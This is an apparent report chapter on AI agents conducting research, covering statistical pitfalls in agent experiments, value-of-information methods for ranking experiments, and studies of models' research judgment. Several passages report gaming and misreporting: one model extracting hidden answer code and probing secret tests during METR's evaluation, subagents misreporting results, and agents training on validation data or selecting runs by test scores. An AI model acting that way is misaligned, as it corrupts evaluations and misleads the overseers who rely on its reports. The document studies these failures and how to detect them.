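An experiment can also fail when the code works and the agent reports honestly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

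The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors then reviewed the two papers on the conference's six-point scale and gave one a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

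Their main objection was to the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated artificially. Many of the tests were underpowered, meaning they would probably miss a real effect. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting an effect that exists, a negative result is only weak evidence that there is no effect. The agents still dropped promising ideas after such results and presented the failures as findings.

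The conclusions were also too broad. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect changed data, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent working on personas relied on a weak comparison, and its main claim no longer held when it gave a rival method the same training budget. Both reviewers also found the papers hard to follow and saw little that was new.

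Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Subagents, which did tasks assigned by the main agent, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The logs helped the team rule out dishonesty, but more complete logs would not have made the research much better, because an expert could see the papers' fatal flaws by reading the papers themselves.

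AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. An internal reviewer rejected the drafts through fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, though this time the agent found a real dataset. Two questions are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team were already sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement.

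The study covered only two papers because each review took an expert days. Ordinary conference review is quicker but much less reliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

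### One model, from 11 hours to 270

Even a careful evaluator's result can depend on how people inspected the runs. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

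The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
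| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

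An evaluator who checked only whether the model passed would have reported the highest figure. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having found the cheating, since any cheating it missed would count as a success. To compare this model with another, a reader would need to know how closely someone had inspected each model's runs.

### Why most positive results can be false

Running more experiments creates a further problem, even if every one is run honestly and has no bugs. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 1% are true. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the experiments will detect an effect for about 80% of the true ideas and wrongly indicate one for about 5% of the false ideas.

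The agents find 8 of the 10 true ideas. They also get positive results for 5% of the 990 false ones, or about 50. Only 8 of the 58 positive results, about 14%, are real. In general, if π is the share of ideas that are true and α is the false-positive rate,

share of positives that are real = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

The share of positive results that are real depends heavily on how many of the tested ideas are true. If 10% of them were true instead of 1%, 64% of the positives would be real. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes a controversial 2005 paper in which Ioannidis suggested that most scientific results were wrong. Agents could increase the share of false positives by making experiments easier to run, because people could then test ideas they would once have dismissed as too unlikely.

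With a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 990 false ideas produce only about 1 false finding, so 89% of positives are real. That percentage assumes power stays at 80%, which takes about 2.2 times as much data per experiment in a standard two-sided test. With the same amount of data, power falls to about 31%, and the agents find only about 3 of the 10 true ideas.

Replication (repeating the experiment on new data) often takes fewer resources because only the positive results need it. The table compares the resources these options require, in multiples of one original experiment.

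| Approach | True findings | False findings | Share real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 8 | 50 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% threshold, same data | 3 | 1 | 76% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% threshold, more data | 8 | 1 | 89% | 2,200 |
| 5% threshold, one replication | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% | 1,058 |
| 5% threshold, two replications | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% | 1,067 |

Two replications add less than 7% to the work and remove nearly all the false findings, but about three of the eight true findings fail at least one replication by chance. The calculation holds only if chance is the only source of error. If the code leaks test data into training, a replication with the same code will repeat the mistake and appear to confirm the result.

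### Picking the best of many runs

A similar problem arises when an agent tries many versions of one method. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, with a true score of 80%, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 100 will score about 82.5% on average through luck alone. A single run has about a 1 in 160 chance of scoring that high, but there is a nearly even chance that at least one of 100 runs will.

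Luck on this scale could easily be mistaken for progress. In the earlier example of a weak model supervising a strong one, the floor was 60 and the ceiling 80, so a lucky gain of 2.5 points would look like closing an eighth of the gap. The effect grows slowly with the number of runs. The best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. If the agent ran the winning version again, its score would on average fall back to 80%.

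Luo and colleagues found that AI research systems sometimes select runs by their test scores. They gave each system five candidate experiments and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. (Validation data is data that researchers hold back from training and use to compare versions.) The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the swap. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%. Once a system has used the test data to choose a run, that data can no longer provide an independent check of the result.

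In practice, reusing the same data often does less harm than this suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents improve models on eight datasets, sometimes across several hundred attempts. The agents saw only their validation scores, while the researchers also tracked performance on a third set hidden from the agents. On all eight datasets, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on the hidden set.

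One reason may be that the validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard deviation of a score on 5,000 examples is about 0.4 points, so the best of 100 equally good models would gain at most about 1 point by chance. On 200 examples, it could gain about 5. Another explanation, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful methods are simple. A description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) was usually enough for a fresh agent to match the original result, which leaves little room for details that suit only one dataset.

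The agents behaved very differently when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", and they often trained on those examples. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent reported a new best score, that score was more than 10% better than the agent's score on a third dataset.

### What better checking costs

The most direct protection is test data that the agent has never seen. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes using one score to guide the search and a separate, protected test to decide what counts as a discovery. The protected data must be large enough to produce a clear result, and the researchers can't use it for anything else. If they look at the result and then have the agent try to improve it, they need new data for the next test.

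Researchers can make data last longer by giving the agent less feedback. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each new model beat the best so far. The agents did at least as well as those that saw exact scores. This also allows a guarantee. If N is the number of different feedback histories that could have led to a model, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of error, the measured accuracy differs from the true one by at most

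√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 5,000 validation examples and 50 attempts, about 14 million histories could lead to a seventh improvement. If a 5% chance of error is divided equally among seven improvements, the margin of error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. These margins are guaranteed only if the agent receives no other information about the validation data, and they are too wide to confirm a gain of half a point.

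Replication works best when the second attempt doesn't reuse the first one's code. In the experiment with exposed data, Bertran and colleagues gave fresh agents the training data and a description of at most 128 tokens, but no validation data. The agents reproduced none of the 38 inflated results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. A short description may leave out something that mattered, so a failed replication is a reason to look more closely rather than proof that the result was inflated. For a large training run, even one replication may cost too much.

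Fixing the analysis plan in advance makes selective reporting harder. The researcher or agent writes down the hypothesis, the measurement and the stopping rule before seeing any results. Dong did this for his studies of AI auditors and rejected five of his hypotheses under his own rules. This approach is less flexible, because a surprising pattern in the data then needs a new experiment to confirm it. It also protects less well against selective reporting by agents, since an agent can easily write a thousand plans and report one. Readers therefore need to know how many plans there were, as well as whether the agent followed the one it reported. A plan also doesn't fix a weak design. GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses in the repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' project, but its experiments were still too small.

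A complete log shows how many attempts the agent made. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The software that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent that writes its own could leave out failures or claim afterwards to have predicted a result. Companies may not want to publish logs that contain confidential methods. Few people could read the logs in full, so reviewers would depend on AI auditors, which raise false alarms.

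Most of these measures use computing, data or storage to save expert time. If an expert needs two days to judge each positive result, the 58 positives from the 1,000 ideas would take 116 working days. About five would remain after two automatic replications, and the expert could judge those in roughly ten days. The expert would still have to decide whether the baselines were fair and the conclusions justified, because a replication can repeat the flaws of a badly designed experiment.

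## How can researchers decide which experiments are worth running?

Replication reduces the number of results an expert has to judge, but only after the team has run every experiment. The team can save more of the expert's time by skipping experiments whose results would not affect what it does next. The value of information from an experiment is the expected value of the best decision after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best decision now. An experiment is worth running if its value of information exceeds the combined cost of computing and having people check the result.

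### What a test is worth

In this invented example, a team is considering a change to its training method. The change would gain the team $100,000 if it is good and lose $40,000 if it is bad. A test passes 80% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. Before the test, the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the change is good. This probability is called the prior.

If the team adopted the change without a test, it would lose $26,000 on average. Its best decision now is therefore to reject the change, which is worth $0. With the test, it adopts the change only after a positive result, which is worth

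0.1 × 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.9 × 0.05 × $40,000 = $8,000 − $1,800 = $6,200

So the test is worth $6,200. With a 1% prior, the same calculation gives $800 − $1,980, a loss of $1,180. A positive result would raise the probability of a good change to about 14%, but the team needs about 29% to break even. The team should reject the change whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

| Prior | Best decision without the test | Value of the test |
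|---|---|---|
| 1% | Reject | $0 |
| 10% | Reject | $6,200 |
| 28.6% | Either (break-even) | $21,400 |
| 50% | Adopt | $9,000 |
| 70% | Adopt | $0 |

The test is most useful when the team has no clear preference between adopting the change and rejecting it. When the change has a 70% chance of being good, the test is worthless again, because it misses a fifth of good changes and so the team should adopt the change even after a negative result.

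No experiment on this change can be worth more than a perfect test. If the change has a 10% prior probability of gaining $100,000, a perfect test would be worth $10,000. A team can therefore turn down any experiment that costs more than $10,000 without working out how accurate it would be.

Checking an experiment's result adds to its cost but protects its value. If an expert spends two days on the result at $150 an hour, the review costs $2,400. With $500 of computing, the experiment costs $2,900, which leaves $3,300 of the $6,200. If nobody checks and faulty code lets 20% of bad changes pass instead of 5%, the test is worth $800 before costs, and above about 22% it is worth nothing. An expert who brings the rate from 20% to 5% therefore adds $5,400 of value for $2,400.

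### Which idea to test first

This calculation treats each idea separately, but some ideas compete. A training run needs only one optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, so a team that has found a very good one has less reason to test others. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for testing such alternatives one at a time. Each idea gets an index z, which solves

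c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of the test, x is the uncertain payoff and E is the average over possible payoffs. If the team already had a payoff equal to the index, the test would be only just worth running. The team tests ideas in descending order of index and stops when its best result so far exceeds the next index.

If an idea yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes c = p(R − z), so z = R − c/p.

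| Idea | Average payoff | Index if the test costs 1 | Index if the test costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 50% chance of 40 | 20 | 38 | 22 |

When tests cost little, the team should test the long shot first, even though its average payoff is half that of the safer idea. If the long shot succeeds, the team can skip the other test. If the team instead starts with the safer idea and gains 40, it should still test the long shot, so it doesn't save a test. When each test costs 9, the team should start with the safer idea. If it gains 40, testing the long shot would add another 6 on average, which is less than the test costs.

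With only two ideas, the order makes little difference, and knowing when to stop is worth more. At a cost of 1, the better order yields 26.1 on average and the worse one 26.0. At a cost of 9, the better order yields 11.5 and the worse one 10.9, while a team that ran both tests regardless of the first result would average 10.

Much of the cost of 9 may be human time, for example 1 for computing and 8 for checking. If every result needs the same check, time-consuming checks push a team towards safe ideas. If the expert checks only apparent successes, the long shot rarely uses any expert time. Its index becomes 82, compared with 30 for the safer idea, and it goes first again. A quick and reliable way to dismiss failures therefore helps ambitious research most. Reliability matters because weak tests can eliminate good ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped promising ideas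 after such tests.

Weitzman notes that the rule assumes that one result reveals nothing about the other ideas, that the team tests one idea at a time, and that it has the resources to test them all if necessary. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extended the index to many cases in which a searcher learns about the remaining options along the way. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) found that both the order and the stopping point may change if the searcher can accept an option without testing it, as when a team adopts an untested change.

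Agents can run many tests at once, so the order in which they run matters less. But an expert still checks the results one at a time, and can use the same index to decide which to check first. Here c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the result is real, and R is its value if it is real.

### Small pilots and successive halving

Weitzman's rule also assumes that a team commits all the resources for a test before it learns anything. In practice, the team can start with a pilot and continue only if the results look promising. In 2013, the team behind Microsoft's search engine, Bing, described starting many features in a small experiment before showing them to about 10% of users. Its software automatically stopped experiments that seriously worsened important measures.

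Successive halving applies this idea to many candidates. The team gives each one a small, equal amount of computing time, drops the weaker half, gives more time to the rest, and repeats until one remains. For example, 16 versions of a training method might each run for one hour. The best eight then run for two more hours, the best four of those for four more hours, and the last two for eight more hours. This takes 64 hours of computing, compared with 240 if all 16 versions ran for the full 15 hours.

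The team has to decide how many candidates to start with, since a larger number leaves less computing for each. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains when an early comparison is safe. If two candidates will end with errors of 2.50 and 2.54, the team can be sure which is better once each is within 0.02 of its final value. This takes longer if training converges slowly or if the candidates are nearly equal. Teams rarely know in advance how fast training will converge or how close the candidates will be, so Hyperband repeats successive halving with several starting numbers of candidates. On the problems Li and colleagues tested, it was 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that use earlier results to choose which settings to try next.

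### When early results mislead

An early ranking can be wrong because the order may change later in training. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the model's weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with ten alternatives. As the learning rate fell, the optimizers' error curves sometimes crossed more than once, so a team that stopped early could have picked the wrong one.

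A partly finished run is also a poor substitute for a short, complete one. *EvoLM* (2025) found that models taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token training run performed worse than models whose whole training was planned for those amounts. A fairer pilot would give each candidate a short but complete training schedule, although the team might then have to retrain the best ones from the beginning.

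Early results seem more useful for identifying weak candidates than for choosing the best one. *Super Apriel* (2026) ranked many ways of configuring a model to run at different speeds. Early and final rankings correlated above 0.98 overall, but the order of the best configurations kept changing in the larger of the two models, which had 15 billion parameters. The early choices still ended up close to the best. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared training settings for models of three sizes. For two of them, the setting that led after about 20% of the run was the eventual best. For the smallest, the eventual best setting did not lead until about 70% of the run. Keeping several finalists is therefore safer than narrowing the field to one.

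Teams also save computing by testing on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of training data. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that ranked higher with 150-million-parameter models was also better for a 1-billion-parameter model. If choosing the better of two collections is worth $100,000 and the team would otherwise choose at random, such an experiment is worth about $30,000. The true value may differ, since mistakes are probably more common when the collections are nearly equal, and those mistakes cost less. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models generally predicted the effects of training data on larger models well, but models about 370 times smaller than the target predicted them poorly.

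Settings can matter as much as size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version did better at one learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Their explanation starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step reduces the error on held-out text by about

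η × alignment − (η²/2) × curvature

Alignment measures how closely the step matches the direction that would reduce that error, and curvature measures how much of the gain is lost by overshooting. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 10 and a curvature of 8, while dataset B has an alignment of 9 and a curvature of 2. A reduces the error more at a learning rate of 0.1 (0.96 versus 0.89), but B reduces it more at a learning rate of 1 (8 versus 6).

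The team that trains the large model will tune the learning rate to the chosen data. For the small models, Wang and colleagues recommend a very low learning rate, where alignment dominates. Across 23 datasets, this raised the correlation between the small model's ranking of the datasets and that of a tuned, larger model to above 0.95. The larger models had at most 1 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the biggest models that companies train.

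### How companies and research systems narrow the field

AI companies have published little about how they rank experiments. Wang and colleagues report that data teams at leading companies routinely use small models to choose training data, then pass their recommendation to another team that tunes and trains the full model. In Anthropic's project on weak models supervising strong ones, people set priorities mainly by choosing the problem and the scoring.

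*OPTScientist* (2026) gives a more detailed account of an automated research system that searches for new optimizers. The system tests candidates on models of four sizes, from about 50 million to 514 million parameters, and gives most weight to stability and performance at the largest size. It may use tests that need less compute while it explores, but a separate, longer test determines the final choice because, according to the paper, the winners of the exploratory tests can be brittle, use too much memory or work well only in short runs.

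This arrangement also suits a team with few experts. Automated tests can remove most candidates, so the experts can concentrate on the final comparison. This works only if the tests rarely discard good ideas, which the team can check by occasionally running a discarded candidate to the end.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

A team that can adopt several ideas together doesn't need to find a single winner, but it still has to decide whether to divide its resources among a few precise tests or many rough ones. Websites face this choice in A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) found in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that the better choice depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from a few huge successes.

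If nearly all ideas have modest effects, a small test is almost worthless because its result is too noisy to change the decision, as with the 1% prior in the earlier example. If a few ideas have enormous effects, even a rough test will find them, and a more precise test mostly adds small gains.

A preliminary version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), gives a short argument for where the line falls. Assume that the chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x^−α, so that a lower α means huge effects are more common. A test with n users can reliably detect effects above a size proportional to 1/√n. If the team adopts only ideas with effects above that size, the value of a small test is proportional to

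n^((α − 1)/2)

With α at 5, doubling the number of users in a test quadruples its value, so the team should run fewer, larger tests. With α at 2, doubling the users raises its value by only 41%, while testing twice as many ideas doubles the total value. The threshold is α = 3, where value grows in proportion to the number of users.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 Bing tests averaging about 20 million users each. α was 1.15 for the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. They calculated that a test with 1 million users would capture about 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%. For two measures of long-term use, however, α was close to 4, which favours large tests.

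They warn against applying the Bing results elsewhere. Their calculation assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones and that running a test costs nothing. In machine-run research, each extra test may produce another result for an expert to check.

A strict threshold limits that burden. If the team follows up only results at least five standard errors above zero, a useless idea will pass by chance in about one in 3.5 million tests. A threshold does not protect against faulty code, which can produce enormous apparent effects. Azevedo and colleagues removed tests with signs of technical problems because a few of these can make huge successes look more common than they are. A research team that skipped this step might mistake bugs for breakthroughs and decide to run even more small tests.

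### Estimating priors and payoffs

Researchers often cannot say whether an idea has a 1% or a 10% chance of success. In the first example, the test is worth nothing at 1% and $6,200 at 10%. It may be easier to judge whether the chance is above the threshold at which the test becomes useful, which is about 2.4% in that example. If the team is confident that the chance is above or below that threshold, it doesn't need an exact figure.

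Researchers can start with the results of past experiments. Kohavi reports in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft succeeded, but only 10% to 20% at Bing, and that features a competitor has already tested and released are more likely to succeed. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* how to use results from many past tests to improve the estimate of each test's effect.

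These rates may not apply to ideas from agents. If people used to propose only their best ten ideas and an agent now proposes a thousand, the average idea is probably worse. A team should keep separate records for each source of ideas.

Expert screening can also be less accurate than it looks. In some areas of Bing, about 20% of ideas failed screening and never reached an A/B test. According to Azevedo and colleagues, preliminary evidence suggested that the screening did little to predict how ideas would perform with users. A team can check its own screening by testing a random sample of the ideas it rejects.

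Payoffs are easier to estimate when a result saves something that has a price. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the best new optimizers to reach the same result in a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. On a $10 million training run with AdamW, a 1.4-fold reduction in data would save about $2.9 million, and a 1.1-fold reduction about $0.9 million. If each step of the new optimizer cost 10% more, the smaller saving would disappear. A team that estimated the payoff from the small model would greatly overvalue further tests.

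### Experiments with no decision in view

Some experiments are useful even though nobody can name a decision that depends on them. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Before such a run, the team cannot list its options for fixing a fault that nobody has imagined, so a calculation based only on known options would wrongly value the run at zero.

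An exploratory run may also affect many later experiments. If 20 planned tests at $1,000 each depend on the same untested assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being false, a run that settles the question saves $10,000 on average. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with options that reveal more about the others, but he found no simple rule for this.

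A team can defend almost any wasteful experiment as exploratory. Agents can also produce far more unexpected patterns than people can study, and many of those patterns will be due to chance. A fixed budget for exploration helps with both problems, as long as it limits expert hours as well as computing. The team can then treat whatever it finds as a hypothesis for a new test, and cut back on kinds of exploration that never lead to such tests. The size of the budget is a matter of judgment, and probably depends on how well the team already understands the subject.

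### A procedure for ranking experiments

A team could combine these methods as follows.

1. Write down what the team would do without the result, and which result would change that. If no plausible result would, drop the experiment or charge it to the exploratory budget.
2. Estimate the prior from similar past ideas, the gain and loss from the decision, and the test's error rates. Calculate the value of information for a low and a high prior, and drop the experiment if it is too low in both cases.
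3. Add up the computing cost and the expert hours, including time spent checking negative results.
4. Use short, complete pilots to remove weak candidates. Keep several finalists and compare them at a scale closer to the one that matters.
5. Rank the remaining experiments by net value per expert hour if expert time is the bottleneck. If the team will use only one of the ideas, follow Weitzman's order and stopping rule instead.
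6. Record the estimates before each run and compare them with the results. Run a few rejected ideas at random to check the screening.

The table applies the fifth step to four experiments whose results the team could use together. The figures are invented. Net value is the value of information minus the cost of computing.

| Experiment | Value of information | Computing | Expert hours | Net value per expert hour |
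|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6,200 | $500 | 16 | $356 |
| B | $4,000 | $400 | 8 | $450 |
| C | $9,000 | $6,000 | 4 | $750 |
| D | $2,000 | $200 | 2 | $900 |

If the expert's time costs $150 an hour, all four experiments are worth running. But if the expert has only 16 hours, experiment A would use all of them for a net value of $5,700. Experiments B, C and D together would take 14 hours and yield $8,400, leaving two hours for an exploratory result.

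## Can AI models choose the experiments themselves?

A team could ask a model to rank its experiments. Most evidence on how well this works concerns choices within a problem that a person has already set, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. There is much less evidence on how well models choose the problem itself.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested Claude models on decisions that its researchers had faced between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem chose a direction that sent the session off course for a while. Each model saw only the work before that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better.

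The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models beat the researcher only about 20% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on which moments Anthropic selected. Suppose a person and a model are equally skilled, and each independently picks the better of two directions 70% of the time. The model beats the person at 70% of the moments when the person picked the worse direction, and at none of the moments when the person picked the better one. A score of 64% on detours therefore doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the researcher, and Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison.

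An overall score would depend on how common each kind of decision is. If 30% of decisions were like the detours and the rest were like the strong choices, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher about 33% of the time. It would reach 50% only if about two thirds of decisions were like the detours.

The judge also had information about where the researcher's direction had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so a suggestion could win simply by avoiding a known mistake. The judge might also favour ideas from other Claude models. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check for bias, and the model's low win rate on them shows that the judge doesn't always pick the model's suggestion, though it may still be biased towards it.

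The improvement between models is better evidence, because all the models were tested on the same moments. But the rise from 51% to 64% is a difference of about 17 moments, and each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

### The weak-supervision project

In Anthropic's April 2026 project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, agents that designed every experiment themselves recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took five days but worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would have worked 112 hours, so the agents had far more time to try things.

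Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the company deliberately chose a problem suited to automation, because a single objective score measures success. Its researchers also gave each agent a different, intentionally vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

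The methods did not transfer reliably. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, two subjects the agents had not used to develop it. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. They tested only one method at that scale and suspect they applied it too simply, so the result is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work on large models.

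### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten targets, each a known kind of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false belief. For each target, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small model, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

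For all ten failures, the top method also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

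Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result. An idea that reduced deception but damaged the model's mathematics scored zero, and the researcher could not try a milder version. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it.

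Another of their experiments gives better evidence about who should choose the direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. In the April project, however, starting directions from people had helped a lot. The later agents used a newer model and began with a literature survey, which may have given them enough good starting points. They needed little originality, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) built on a published approach.

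### Can models predict which ideas will work?

An agent that can try 150 methods may succeed even if it chooses badly. Researchers can measure judgment separately by asking a model to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested this with 288 ideas for eight small tasks, such as predicting taxi fares, and analysed 269 of them. Models had proposed the ideas, half to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score, the idea and the code change.

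| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction predicted correctly | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² measures how closely the predictions follow the actual changes, where 1 means that the two fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other. The last column estimates the gain from running only the model's top-ranked idea, as a fraction of the gain from running the best idea. Both gains are measured relative to the average idea. Under a simple statistical model, this fraction equals the square root of R².

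Even the best model, Opus 5.5, made large mistakes. It predicted that one change to a dog-breed classifier would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. The 82% may also overstate how well models would screen real ideas, because people rarely propose changes they think will make things worse. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but cannot replace them.

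Imperfect predictions can still save computing time. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a model chose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach the performance it usually reached in 24.

Models seem to be worse at ranking experiments they designed themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent research papers and asked for five small follow-up experiments at a time, ranked by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. In 38% of cases, the model's top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, picking the experiment the model wrote first worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

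The first choices also tended to be safe. They met the target the model had set in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for the last choices. A team that judged an agent by its success rate could therefore end up with many obvious experiments. Kanke had no human comparison. Models also rated the value of every experiment, and people might have ranked the experiments differently.

### Do models agree with experts about what is worth studying?

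Other tests compare models' preferences with those of researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic helped run this study, but *Ideation Arena* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate set of expert votes, which 14 models matched 60% to 73% of the time.

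Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure, since a model could be right when the experts are wrong. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by comparing proposals that models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the mismatch wasn't due to models finding good ideas that people had missed.

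### Is research judgment a capability that training can improve?

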